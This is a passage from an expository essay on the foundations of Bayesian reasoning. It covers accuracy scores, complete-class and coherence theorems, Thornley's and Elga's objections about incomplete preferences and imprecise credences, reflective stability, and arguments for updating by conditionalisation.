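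The formula uses a probability p that the person need not have had. We can get p from the same kind of separation argument as in the complete-class theorem. If no small change to the person's numbers would improve the total score in every world, there are non-negative weights on the worlds, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average score has zero gradient at those numbers. These weights are a prior, and the formula gives each proposition's probability under it.

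If we cube the errors instead of squaring them, the formula becomes p = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). For three equally likely colours, p is 1/3 when x is about 0.414, so the best numbers add up to 1.24. They score 0.343 whichever colour comes up, while giving each colour 1/3 scores 0.370, which is worse. The coherent numbers are therefore dominated under this score, but the formula still converts the undominated numbers into probabilities.

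Of the accuracy results, this one is closest to Cox's theorem, since both conclude that the numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. Molinari cites two interpretations by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. If only comparisons such as "more confident in A than in B" matter, the rescaled numbers express the same beliefs as the originals. If the numbers themselves matter, the theorem shows how much we have to assume to get actual probabilities.

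Lindley's theorem, unlike Cox's, does not require a dense set of plausibilities, because the score is defined for every number even when there are only a few propositions. For example, Halpern's reasoner with twelve possibilities breaks the product rule, so its numbers are dominated under the Brier score. This result requires scoring conditional beliefs as well, and counting "A given B" only when B is true. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, point out that de Finetti and Lindley took this treatment of conditional propositions for granted.

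Lindley also concluded that belief functions were inadmissible. Goodman and colleagues show that this was too sweeping, because some belief functions are probabilities on another scale. One example is the square of a probability function. With three equally likely colours, it gives 1/9 to each colour and 4/9 to any two, and some scores make these numbers undominated. But the belief function for Ellsberg's urn can't be converted to probabilities in the way Lindley requires. It gives 0 to black, 0 to yellow and 2/3 to "black or yellow". Since it also gives 0 to impossible propositions, the formula that converts its values to probabilities would have to give black and yellow a probability of 0 each, and so give "black or yellow" 0 too. The formula would then turn both 0 and 2/3 into 0, which Lindley's conditions don't allow.

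### Adding up the scores

Adding the scores assumes that we can judge each belief separately. Joyce leaves open whether we should judge them that way, since someone might hold that beliefs are good or bad only as a system. Lindley's theorem depends on adding the scores. Goodman and colleagues found other ways of combining them under which some undominated numbers cannot be turned into probabilities.

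The score need not be a sum over individual beliefs if it is strictly proper. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, Pruss (2021) extends the theorem of Predd and colleagues to scores that evaluate a whole set of beliefs at once. We can therefore drop either the sum or strict propriety and keep a link to probability, but these results do not cover dropping both.

### Scoring beliefs that are not single numbers

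All of these scores take one number for each proposition. Suppose someone instead has an interval of 0.2 to 0.8 for A. We could average the Brier scores of the two ends, which gives 0.34 whether A is true or false. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 in both cases, so it dominates the interval. We could instead give the interval a better score of 0.20 in both cases. But then someone who knows that a coin is fair, and so has a credence of 0.5 in heads, would expect to become more accurate by switching to the interval.

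The same problem affects any score that measures inaccuracy by a single number. If we plot the scores when A is true against the scores when A is false, the single-number credences trace a curve. If an interval's scores fall on or above the curve, some single number does at least as well whether A is true or false. If they fall below it, some probability gives the interval a better expected score than it gives itself. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

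A Bayesian can take this as evidence that intervals have no advantage in accuracy. Someone who uses intervals can reply that a single number is as poorly suited to measuring an interval's accuracy as it is to expressing the belief. The accuracy argument can't settle this dispute, because it assumes numerical beliefs and scores.

### Which worlds count

Dominance also depends on which possibilities we consider. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A do worse than 0.5 in each if exactly one of the two is true. In a world where both were true, the 0.6s would score 0.32 and the 0.5s would score 0.50, so if we allowed that world, the 0.6s would no longer be dominated. The obvious reply is that A and not-A cannot both be true.

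But Dethier (2022) argues that we can't decide which impossible worlds to leave out by considering truth alone. Water can't exist without H₂O, yet someone who has never studied chemistry can reasonably be more confident that a jar contains water than that it contains H₂O. If we counted only worlds that are really possible, this person's beliefs would be dominated. To avoid calling them irrational, we have to include impossible worlds that logic doesn't rule out, and Dethier argues that accuracy gives us no reason to leave out the ones that logic does rule out. People who reject classical logic would leave out different worlds. Molinari extends Lindley's theorem to several non-classical logics, where undominated numbers become probabilities of a correspondingly non-classical kind.

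### Accuracy and the complete-class theorem

The accuracy theorem closely resembles a complete-class theorem. The "actions" are sets of degrees of belief, the loss is the score, and the coherent sets of beliefs form the complete class. Both proofs use convex sets, and both get probabilities by weighting the possible worlds. The chooser doesn't need to randomise here, at least for the Brier score, because the average of two different sets of beliefs always has a lower score than the expected score from choosing between them by coin toss.

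The conclusions differ, though. Wald's theorem covers only the decision at hand. The prior only has to make the chosen rule optimal, so it can be far from what the chooser believes, and many priors may fit. With a strictly proper score, the probabilities are the person's beliefs themselves. The Dutch book argument and Savage's theorem also concern a person's actual degrees of belief, but they rely on bets and acts that the person may never face.

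The accuracy theorem applies only to reasoners that have degrees of belief to score, such as a weather service that publishes percentages. The clinic that treats patients according to a printed card has none, so we can ask whether its policy is dominated but not whether it is coherent.

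## Whether capable systems must avoid dominated choices

Step 2 of the argument for Bayesianism is that a sufficiently capable reasoner meets the conditions of one of the theorems. This seems easy to defend for Wald's theorem, whose main condition is that the reasoner's policy is not dominated. If the clinic's printed card were dominated, the staff could switch to a better one without knowing which world they are in or agreeing on a prior. Training, competition or a system's own efforts to improve should tend to remove dominated policies.

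### Why we might expect waste to disappear

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Swapping these decisions would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. Once no such swaps remain, some price per life fits Robert's decisions, even if he would be horrified to think in those terms. (Options too large for the budget can be exceptions.)

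To include uncertainty, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's puzzle, which Savage at first got wrong by his own standards. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning halved.

Suppose a switch has two settings, "$1 million" and "90% chance of $5 million", and starts on the first. A player who wins a coin toss gets whatever the switch is set to, and a player who loses gets nothing. Before the toss, someone with these preferences pays a cent to change the setting. If they win the toss, they pay another cent to change it back. They would have been better off leaving the switch alone, however the coin landed.

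Yudkowsky acknowledges that none of these examples is a proof and that the real argument is Wald's complete-class theorem. But the examples suggest why a capable system would benefit from avoiding dominated choices, which is the theorem's main condition.

This pressure has limits. Training changes a system according to its performance on the training cases, so it has no effect on waste that would occur only in other situations. Competitors can exploit the Allais preferences only if they can find someone to play the game with the switch. Looking for a better policy also uses resources, and if finding the waste would use more than the waste itself does, the system does better by leaving it in place.

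Whether a choice is wasteful also depends on what the system wants. Someone who pays to travel in a circle may enjoy the trip. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, notes that arguments about sequences of trades need the same outcome to occur at several points. If an agent cares how it reached an outcome, for instance because it values its integrity, then arriving by different routes counts as different outcomes, and the sequence may be impossible to construct. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an imaginary agent who cares only about money, and rejecting any rule that costs this agent money it could have kept. This test might identify the correct rule, but step 2 is a prediction about real systems, so we would still need to know what they care about.

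### Thornley's objection

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no "coherence theorems", in the sense in which writers on AI risk had used the term. Such a theorem would prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems these writers had cited:

- Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derives expected utility from axioms about preferences and does not mention dominated strategies.
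- Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only degrees of belief, not preferences.
- Cox's theorem mentions neither preferences nor dominated strategies.
- The complete-class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes from the start that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances. If the agent doesn't, the theorem does not apply.

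Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone can have a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. They aren't indifferent either, because they still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. This is the same test as in the Booker Prize and French cave example, applied to preferences instead of beliefs.

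Incomplete preferences can lead to losses. Suppose this person has the egg and a dollar. They can swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, so they might make both and lose the dollar.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Someone following it would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley proves that this policy never forces anyone to act against their preferences, provided their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. To see why, suppose someone has turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse than B. The policy rules out B, so it would force them to take C. But by transitivity C is also worse than A, so someone who planned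 ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than A and taken A instead.

The objection weakens the complete-class theorem's conclusions about belief less than it may seem to. The theorem requires a number for how good each result is in each world, but it does not require the chooser to have a view on how to weigh a gain in one world against a loss in another. The prior derived from the theorem supplies those weights. The theorem therefore still applies to a reasoner with incomplete beliefs, so long as the reasoner can compare results within each world.

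If it can't, we can treat "eggs if it rains", "albums if it rains" and so on as separate coordinates, and the proof still gives each one a weight, as it did when Demski replaced worlds with people. But an egg might count for twice as much as an album in one world and half as much in another. The weights would then mix value with probability, so we could not recover a prior from them.

### Replies to Thornley

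The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that it is normal for an English summary to leave some of them out. Shah and Thornley agreed on the mathematical result that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Shah also shared the doubts about completeness, but said that others had raised them before. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. For step 2, it matters more whether capable systems will have complete preferences.

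Another reader suggested that Thornley's policy would gradually make an agent's preferences complete. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the person acts as though they preferred the album to the egg alone. Thornley accepted that an agent that turned down a wide enough range of options would eventually act as though its preferences were complete, but thought this could take a very long time or never happen.

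The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has used money-pump arguments to defend completeness, objected that the policy depends on options that are no longer available. When the person has the album and is offered the egg alone, they don't prefer either to the other, so they have no reason to refuse the egg. Thornley replied that this might show that the policy is irrational, but that anyone making the argument about AI needs to show that advanced systems won't follow it. Such systems would have an obvious motive to follow the policy, since it protects them from losses.

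Thornley seems right about this. Training that penalises the lost dollar can remove the loss either by completing the system's preferences or by making the system remember what it has turned down. The penalty alone gives no reason to expect the first change rather than the second.

A later post, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, gives another argument for Thornley's point about Savage. Savage counts every set of states as an event, and his axioms then lead to probabilities like those in the fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each number has probability zero. Suppose we add a bonus of 1/n units of utility if number n wins. The bonus is positive whichever number wins, but with probability 1 it is smaller than any given positive amount, so its expected value is zero. Someone who follows the axioms is therefore indifferent between having the bonus and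 not having it.

We can avoid this by restricting which sets count as events and requiring additivity for infinite sequences too. The result has no effect on Wald's theorem for finitely many worlds, but it shows that satisfying Savage's axioms is different from always preferring the dominating option.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes a similar argument about incomplete beliefs. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so we might give an interval, such as 10% to 80%.

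Now suppose someone offers us bet A and then, straight after we decide, bet B. We know in advance that both offers are coming, our beliefs won't change in between, and we care only about money:

| Bets we accept | Gain if toothpaste | Gain if not |
|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

If toothpaste has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. These add up to 5 whatever p is, so someone with a single probability always finds at least one of the bets attractive. With an interval of 10% to 80%, bet A could be worth anything from −5 to 12.5, and bet B anything from −7.5 to 10. Many rules for choosing with intervals allow us to refuse a bet whose average value could be negative, so we could refuse both and miss the certain $5 from taking them together.

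Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is to bet as though our probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%, which makes both bets attractive. But then a ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to us, and someone who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact probability should find an exact price just as hard to justify.

Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow our interval to between 60% and 80%, so that we accept bet B. But refusing a bet gives us no evidence about the bag. Elga compares this narrowing to becoming confident that it will rain because we have chosen to wear a rain poncho.

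Elga also considers a rule that takes account of earlier choices. If we refuse bet A, we plan to accept bet B, and we keep to that plan. This secures a good result without committing us to one exact probability. Thornley's policy has the same structure, because it also lets options we have already turned down affect what we do next.

Elga argues against such a rule with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and assigns rain a wide interval of probabilities. In one situation, she refuses bet A and is then offered bet B. In the other, she is offered only bet B. When she considers bet B, her beliefs and the possible gains and losses are the same in both situations, but the rule allows her to refuse it only in the second. Elga asks why breaking a plan should matter to someone who doesn't mind breaking plans.

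This objection assumes what philosophers call separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on what could have happened earlier. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, argues that we can't defend separability on the grounds that people who violate it end up badly off by their own standards. If someone's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what they ultimately want, Thoma argues, we can't show that their choices over time are irrational.

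A machine that violates separability has a practical disadvantage because it has to remember what it has refused. If Sally refuses bet A and then hands her affairs to a colleague without mentioning the refusal, the colleague may refuse bet B as well. An observer who sees only the offer of bet B also can't predict Sally's choice from her beliefs and the stakes alone.

### A rule that looks ahead

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler points out that Elga calculates the value of bet A as though no other bet were coming. Someone who expects to accept bet B afterwards should value bet A at $5, whether or not the next object is toothpaste. Chandler shows that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle holds for at least one well-known rule for choosing with sets of probabilities, though the most permissive rules still violate it. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*,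 Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the original argument fails against one rule. Under this rule, we predict our own later choices and choose the option whose lowest expected value, across the probabilities in the interval, is highest. Suppose we have accepted bet A. Its expected value alone could be as low as −$5, while adding bet B guarantees a total gain of $5, so we would accept bet B. If we had refused bet A, we would also refuse bet B, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50. Accepting bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so we accept both bets.

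We can follow this rule without remembering which options we refused. It treats bet B differently depending on whether we already hold bet A, but holding bet A affects how much money we could end up with, so Sally's case is no objection.

The rule has a different drawback. It sometimes requires us to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a fair coin toss has nothing to do with the bag, and a bet on it pays $15 for heads and loses $10 for tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, so we would accept it. Before we decide, a friend who has seen both the coin and the next object offers to tell us whether exactly one of "heads" and "toothpaste" is true.

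If the friend says no, the coin landed heads exactly when the toothpaste claim is true, so our probability of heads widens to a range of 10% to 80%. If the friend says yes, the range is 20% to 90%. Either way, the bet's lowest expected value is negative, so we would refuse it and get nothing. We would therefore pay up to $2.50 for our friend to keep quiet.

Paying is a dominated choice because paying $1 and then betting leaves us exactly $1 worse off than listening for free and betting anyway. The rule leads us to pay because we correctly predict that we would refuse the bet after listening.

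We could avoid this by choosing a complete policy before hearing from our friend and keeping to it. By Wald's theorem, an undominated policy is optimal for some prior in the problem it covers. For example, accepting both of Elga's bets is optimal for anyone whose probability of toothpaste is between 40% and 60%. We could therefore act as if we had a single probability while our actual belief remained an interval from 10% to 80%. But after hearing from our friend, we would again face Elga's question of why we should still follow an earlier plan.

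### Choosing a successor

A system that can modify itself or build another system has a further way to remove its own faults. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it builds only successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer, which accepts any result that is good enough, is not stable in this sense. It would accept building another satisficer, but it might also build a maximiser, since the maximiser's results would be good enough too.

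In April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* turned this idea into a theorem. There are finitely many possible outcomes, and each available action leads to a lottery over them. The theorem assumes two axioms:

1. **Consequentialism.** The agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the ordered list of lotteries on offer. Always taking the first action satisfies this, and so does choosing completely at random.
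2. **Reflective stability.** A retiring leader chooses a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios with known probabilities. If some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must give the same overall chances of each outcome as appointing that candidate.

An agent satisfies both axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties.

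Allais's preferences show how an agent can fail the second axiom. Suppose a leader is appointing a successor, who has a 50% chance of being offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and otherwise gets nothing. The leader and one candidate would take the certain million, while the other candidate would take the gamble. Appointing the first candidate gives a 50% chance of $1 million, and appointing the second gives a 45% chance of $5 million. The leader prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, and so appoints the candidate who would choose differently from the leader.

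The general proof uses the fact that the leader sees only the overall lottery each candidate would produce. Suppose the leader declines to shift the chances of the outcomes in a certain direction in one scenario, and declines to shift them in the opposite direction in another. We can then construct two succession problems with the same list of overall lotteries. The candidate who matches the leader produces the first lottery on the list in one problem and the second lottery in the other. Reflective stability requires the leader to choose differently in the two problems, but consequentialism requires the same choice in both.

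So if the leader ever passes up a shift in one direction, it never passes up a shift in the opposite direction. The passed-up shifts and their opposites therefore form two convex sets that don't overlap, and a hyperplane separates them, as in the proof of the complete-class theorem. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives a utility for each outcome, and the leader always goes as far in that direction as it can.

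The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function or consistent preferences, but it does assume consequentialism, which is a much stronger assumption than its name suggests. It rules out Thornley's policy and Elga's planning rule, since both depend on options that are no longer available. *On The Independence Axiom*, published a month earlier, argues that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. That claim is compatible with the theorem if such agents choose a whole plan and keep to it, because their later choices then depend on more than the lotteries still available to them.

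A reader also objected that people sometimes value an action, such as climbing a mountain, for its own sake and not only for its results. The theorem's author replied that climbing is better treated as an outcome, but accepted that the theorem does not cover agents who care directly about their own actions.

Reflective stability is also demanding, because it has to hold for every possible set of candidates and scenarios, including ones the agent will never face. The author grants that people rarely choose their successors, but hopes a similar result applies to thought, since choosing a plan is a little like choosing who will act on it. The author lists several problems with this comparison, including that real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves.

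This last problem limits what the theorem implies about belief. Its lotteries come with their probabilities already given, so it covers what an agent does with probabilities but not how it arrives at them. An agent could satisfy both axioms while giving toothpaste a probability of 45% both before the stranger opens the bag and after seeing fifty jellyfish in a row.

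## Whether the theorems require updating by Bayes' rule

An agent that gives toothpaste a probability of 45% even after seeing fifty jellyfish could still be following Bayes' rule, because it might have believed from the start that the objects in the bag were independent of each other. But if it initially gave toothpaste only a 1% probability of coming next after fifty jellyfish in a row, then staying at 45% after seeing them violates conditionalisation.

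Cox's proof does not establish that beliefs must be updated by Bayes' rule, though some writers think the theorems require it. *Belief Update*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov and PeerInfinity, concludes from Cox's theorem that "your updating procedure must be the one implied by Bayes' theorem".

### What Cox's theorem leaves out

A conditional plausibility is an opinion we hold now. On a calm day, we can think a power cut would have an even chance of happening if there were a storm. Cox's product rule relates this opinion to our other present opinions, such as how plausible a storm is, but not to the opinions we will hold later.

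The patient who jumped to 60% after a positive test therefore broke none of Cox's rules, and at no time got different answers by reasoning in two ways.

Jaynes's robot conditionalises because Jaynes read pl(A|E) as the plausibility that the robot gives A when E is all its information. When the robot then learns B, it moves to pl(A|B and E). This reading assumes that one function covers every state of information the robot will be in, and that learning B leads to the same plausibilities as supposing B did earlier. Both assumptions are sensible for a robot we are designing, but neither follows from the equations for F and S. The LessWrong post *Radical Probabilism* likewise allows that a Bayesian can accept Bayesian probability without Bayesian updating.

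### Why the best policy agrees with the posterior

Wald's theorem gets closer to a rule for updating because it compares whole policies, chosen before any observation. Suppose a policy d is optimal for a prior P. Its average loss is

sum over w and x of P(w) × P(x|w) × L(w, d(x))
= sum over x of P(x) × [sum over w of P(w|x) × L(w, d(x))].

The second line follows because P(w) × P(x|w) and P(x) × P(w|x) both equal the probability of w and x together. The action d(x) appears only in the bracket for x, so we can choose it separately for each observation. The bracket is the action's expected loss under the posterior. The best policy therefore picks an action that minimizes this expected loss after every observation with positive probability.

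With the two urns and equal prior probabilities, the brackets are:

| Ball drawn | Posterior for urn 1 | Expected loss from saying "urn 1" | Expected loss from saying "urn 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/5 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Green | 7/9 | 1.33 | 7.78 |

If we choose the smaller loss in each row, we say "urn 1" only for green. That rule was also the best of the eight we compared for this prior.

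This result is about actions. After a blue ball, anyone whose probability for urn 1 is below 37.5% will say "urn 2", so someone who moved to 2% would act correctly here despite violating conditionalisation. The clinic's staff, who follow a printed card, needn't change any beliefs.

The weights don't have to be beliefs either. *Complete Class* describes a result by Andrew Critch about groups whose members disagree. Suppose two business partners start with equal influence, and one gives rain a probability of 90% while the other gives it 30%. If they choose a joint plan that can't be improved for one partner without making it worse for the other, as each partner judges it, then the plan must give the first partner three times as much weight as the second if it rains. The weights change exactly as probabilities would under Bayes' rule, although they measure how much each partner's interests count.

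### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a known list of possible observations, exactly one of which we will make. It also requires x to stand for our making the observation, not just for the fact observed. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. We pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors that has no prize behind it, choosing at random if both are empty. If he opens door 3, conditioning on "the host opened door 3" correctly gives door 1 a probability of 1/3, whereas conditioning only on "the prize is not behind door 3" gives it 1/2.

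Some philosophers think that we can't always tell what we have learned, which makes it harder to condition on having learned it. In *Bayes Is Back*, Meehan and Zhang (2025) respond by judging updating rules on their total expected accuracy across different learning situations. They show that conditionalisation does best among rules that respond to the same evidence in the same way in every situation.

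The derivation also assumes that the world doesn't respond to the policy itself. Suppose a blackmailer can tell who would pay and threatens only those people. Once the threat has arrived, paying costs 10 and refusing loses 50, so paying is better. But someone with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the threat never comes. The probability of observing the threat depends on the policy, so we can't choose the best action for each observation separately.

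*Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (Horowitz 2025) gives a similar example about belief. Horowitz is choosing a pet for her son and will match her choice to what you believe. If you learn that the pet is a salamander and become certain that it is red, she will buy the red one. If you are undecided between red and spotted, she will toss a coin. Conditionalising gives red a probability of 1/2, but planning to be certain of red would make you perfectly accurate. Even so, being certain seems irrational, since you have no evidence for red over spotted until you have formed the belief.

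Finally, the derivation assumes that the chooser doesn't forget, which turns out to matter for the absent-minded driver below.

### A Dutch book over time

The philosopher David Lewis devised the best-known argument that directly addresses updating, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with two propositions, taken here to be that there will be a storm tonight and that there will be a power cut tonight. Someone gives each a probability of 1/5 and both together 1/10, so the probability of a power cut given a storm is 1/2.

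Suppose this person plans to give a power cut only 30% on learning that there is a storm. A bookmaker who knows the plan can offer three tickets now and make one more trade if the storm comes. Each price is fair by the person's own probabilities at the time:

| The person | Storm and power cut | Storm, no power cut | No storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a $100 ticket on "storm and power cut" for $10 | +90 | −10 | −10 |
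| Buys a $50 ticket on "no storm" for $40 | −40 | −40 | +10 |
| Buys a $20 ticket on "storm" for $4 | +16 | +16 | −4 |
| If there is a storm, sells a $100 ticket on "power cut" for $30 | −70 | +30 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | −4 |

With the first two tickets, the person in effect buys the power-cut ticket for $50 on condition that there is a storm, and in the last trade they sell it back for $30. The third ticket spreads the bookmaker's profit so that he gains whether or not there is a storm. If the person planned to give a power cut a probability above 50%, the bookmaker could profit by reversing the trades.

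The bookmaker has to know which way the person will depart from conditionalisation. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, the argument works only against a rule fixed in advance, so someone who chooses new beliefs after learning something is not vulnerable. Some fixed rules also avoid a guaranteed loss. Suppose the person will respond to a storm by tossing a coin and adopting 40% confidence in a power cut after heads and 60% after tails. These average to the 50% that conditionalisation requires, so no set of trades guarantees a loss. The person bets just like a conditionaliser who regards the coin as evidence about power cuts.

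We can often redescribe a single change of belief in this way. *Superconditioning* (2024) extends a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell on when a shift in belief could have come from conditionalising on something in a larger set of possibilities. With finitely many possibilities, the only requirement is that none goes from zero to a positive probability. For example, the patient whose probability jumped from 15% to 60% could have noticed a symptom about eight times as likely with the condition as without it. So we can't tell from the jump alone that the patient broke the rule.

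A more serious objection is that the same kind of argument also supports an implausible principle, Bas van Fraassen's Reflection. It requires that, on the supposition that you will later give a claim 90% credence, you give it 90% now. Someone who expects that after several drinks they will feel 90% sure of driving home safely should obviously not defer to that feeling now. Yet if they don't, a bookmaker can run the same trades against them. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) calls the Dutch book for Reflection an unwelcome result. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, rejects Reflection as a requirement of rationality and concludes that conditionalisation is a requirement only under suitable conditions.

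The drinker is exploitable because their later beliefs will be bad, and the sensible response is to stay sober or hand over the car keys. A guaranteed loss over time shows that the earlier and later beliefs don't fit together, but it doesn't show whether they should.

### Expected accuracy

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) argues for conditionalisation without a bookmaker. It proves that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility, which we can take to be accuracy. The proof repeats the planning derivation, with a set of credences in place of an action and the inaccuracy of those credences in place of the loss. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) points out that the score also has to be strictly proper. The posterior then has higher expected accuracy, calculated with its own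 probabilities, than any alternative, so the best plan is to adopt it.

In the storm example, planning to assign a 50% probability to a power cut after a storm has an expected Brier score of 0.25, counting only that belief. Planning to assign 30% has a worse expected score of 0.29. The coin-tossing plan's expected score is also worse, at 0.26, so this argument rules it out even though the Dutch book argument doesn't.

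Peter Brown had given a practical version in 1976, which Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, sets out with almost the same proof. If your later beliefs will guide your later actions, you expect to do at least as well by conditionalising as by any other rule. For instance, the patient who plans to jump to 60% after a positive test is planning to accept treatment with a loss of 2, when declining it has an expected loss of only about 1.5 by the patient's present beliefs.

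Both arguments judge the plan by the prior. Briggs and Pettigrew (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, avoid this by scoring the prior and the plan together. If the plan isn't to conditionalise, some other prior and plan have a better total score in every world. We can check this for the person who plans to give a power cut 30%. The three cases (storm and power cut, storm only, no storm) start with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. An alternative starts with 7.8%, 11.7% and 80.5%, and plans to give a power cut 32% after a storm. Adding the Brier scores before and after the news gives:

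| What happens | Original total | Alternative total |
|---|---|---|
| Storm and power cut | 2.440 | 2.437 |
| Storm, no power cut | 1.640 | 1.639 |
| No storm | 0.060 | 0.058 |

The improvement is tiny, but it is there in every case. (The alternative doesn't conditionalise either, so it is dominated in turn.)

### Planning to conditionalise and doing it

All these arguments are about which plan is best before the evidence arrives. Suppose the storm has come and the person has moved to 30%. By their new beliefs, 30% has the best expected accuracy. They can agree that they had a better plan before the storm and still see no reason to return to it.

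One reply is to apply the accuracy argument after the evidence has arrived. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed that we use our prior to calculate the expected accuracy of each set of credences, but count only the worlds that fit the evidence. Conditionalising then maximises expected accuracy, and the argument doesn't rely on an earlier plan. Dmitri Gallow objected that the usual reasons for maximising expected utility don't support maximising a sum whose weights add up to less than 1. He also thought that ignoring the excluded worlds showed a concern for evidence that someone who cares only about accuracy needn't have.

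Gallow at first convinced Pettigrew, but *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew 2023) returns to the original argument. Someone who cares about accuracy cares how accurate they actually are, and evidence shows that some worlds are not the actual one. To justify the sum, Pettigrew adapts work by Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran. One of its conditions is that an equal gain and loss in two equally probable worlds cancel out if both worlds fit the evidence.

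"Equally probable" here means equally probable under the prior. The argument is strong against someone who has received the evidence but not yet responded to it, since the prior is the only set of beliefs they have. It is weaker against the person who has already moved to 30%, because they no longer consider a storm with a power cut and a storm without one equally probable.

Horowitz defends conditionalisation as a disposition rather than as a plan. Suppose Donnie thinks that if the new pet is a lizard, it is green, but he is disposed to believe that it is blue if he learns that it is a lizard. From the outside, we can see that this disposition leads to beliefs that are inaccurate by his own lights, given what he has learned. We can criticise the disposition without asking what Donnie planned or whether he should stick to his plan.

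How much the gap matters for step 2 depends on how a system gets its policy. If training or a designer fixes the whole policy in advance, the system carries it out without reconsidering, and the planning derivation describes what it will do after each observation. If the system can rewrite its policy while running, the same question arises as for the person at 30%.

### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalisation applies when we become certain of E. Often we don't. Suppose a home test shows a faint line, and the patient looks at it in poor light and becomes 70% confident that the result is positive. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. If q is the new probability of E, then

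new P(H) = P(H|E) × q + P(H|not-E) × (1 − q).

With the earlier error rates, the probability of the condition is about 15.4% given a positive result and 0.1% given a negative one, so the patient's new probability for the condition is about 10.8%. When q is 1, the rule is ordinary conditionalisation.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine what q should be. Its result can also depend on the order of the evidence. If a second look in better light leads the patient to put the probability of a positive result at 40%, the first look no longer has any effect. The same two looks in reverse order would leave the probability at 70%.

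A strict conditionaliser can treat the line's exact appearance as the observation. To raise the probability of a positive result from 5.85% to 70%, the patient would have to think this appearance about 38 times as likely with a positive result as with a negative one. Jeffrey doubted that we always have a proposition that captures what we saw. This is less of a problem for a machine with digital inputs, because the input itself is an exact record that a policy can depend on.

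Jeffrey's rule still assumes that the probabilities conditional on E stay fixed. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) drops this assumption for cases where learning that E is true also changes our view of how it is true. For example, if we learn from a thud that a window has broken, we might also become more confident that a ball broke it. Yablo's rule lets the experience change both the probability of E and the probabilities of the different ways E could be true. A conditionaliser would answer that we learned more than "the window has broken".

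### Hypotheses that nobody had considered

A doctor who has considered only flu and a cold gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, then hears of a new virus with similar symptoms. The doctor can't use conditionalisation to give the virus a probability, because it had no prior probability. One proposal is to keep the ratio between the probabilities of the old hypotheses. If the virus gets 10%, flu gets 54% and a cold gets 36%. But the proposal doesn't determine the 10%, and keeping the ratio isn't always right. If the doctor favoured flu because of a high temperature and now realises for the first time that thermometers can be faulty, the probability of flu should fall relative to that of a cold.

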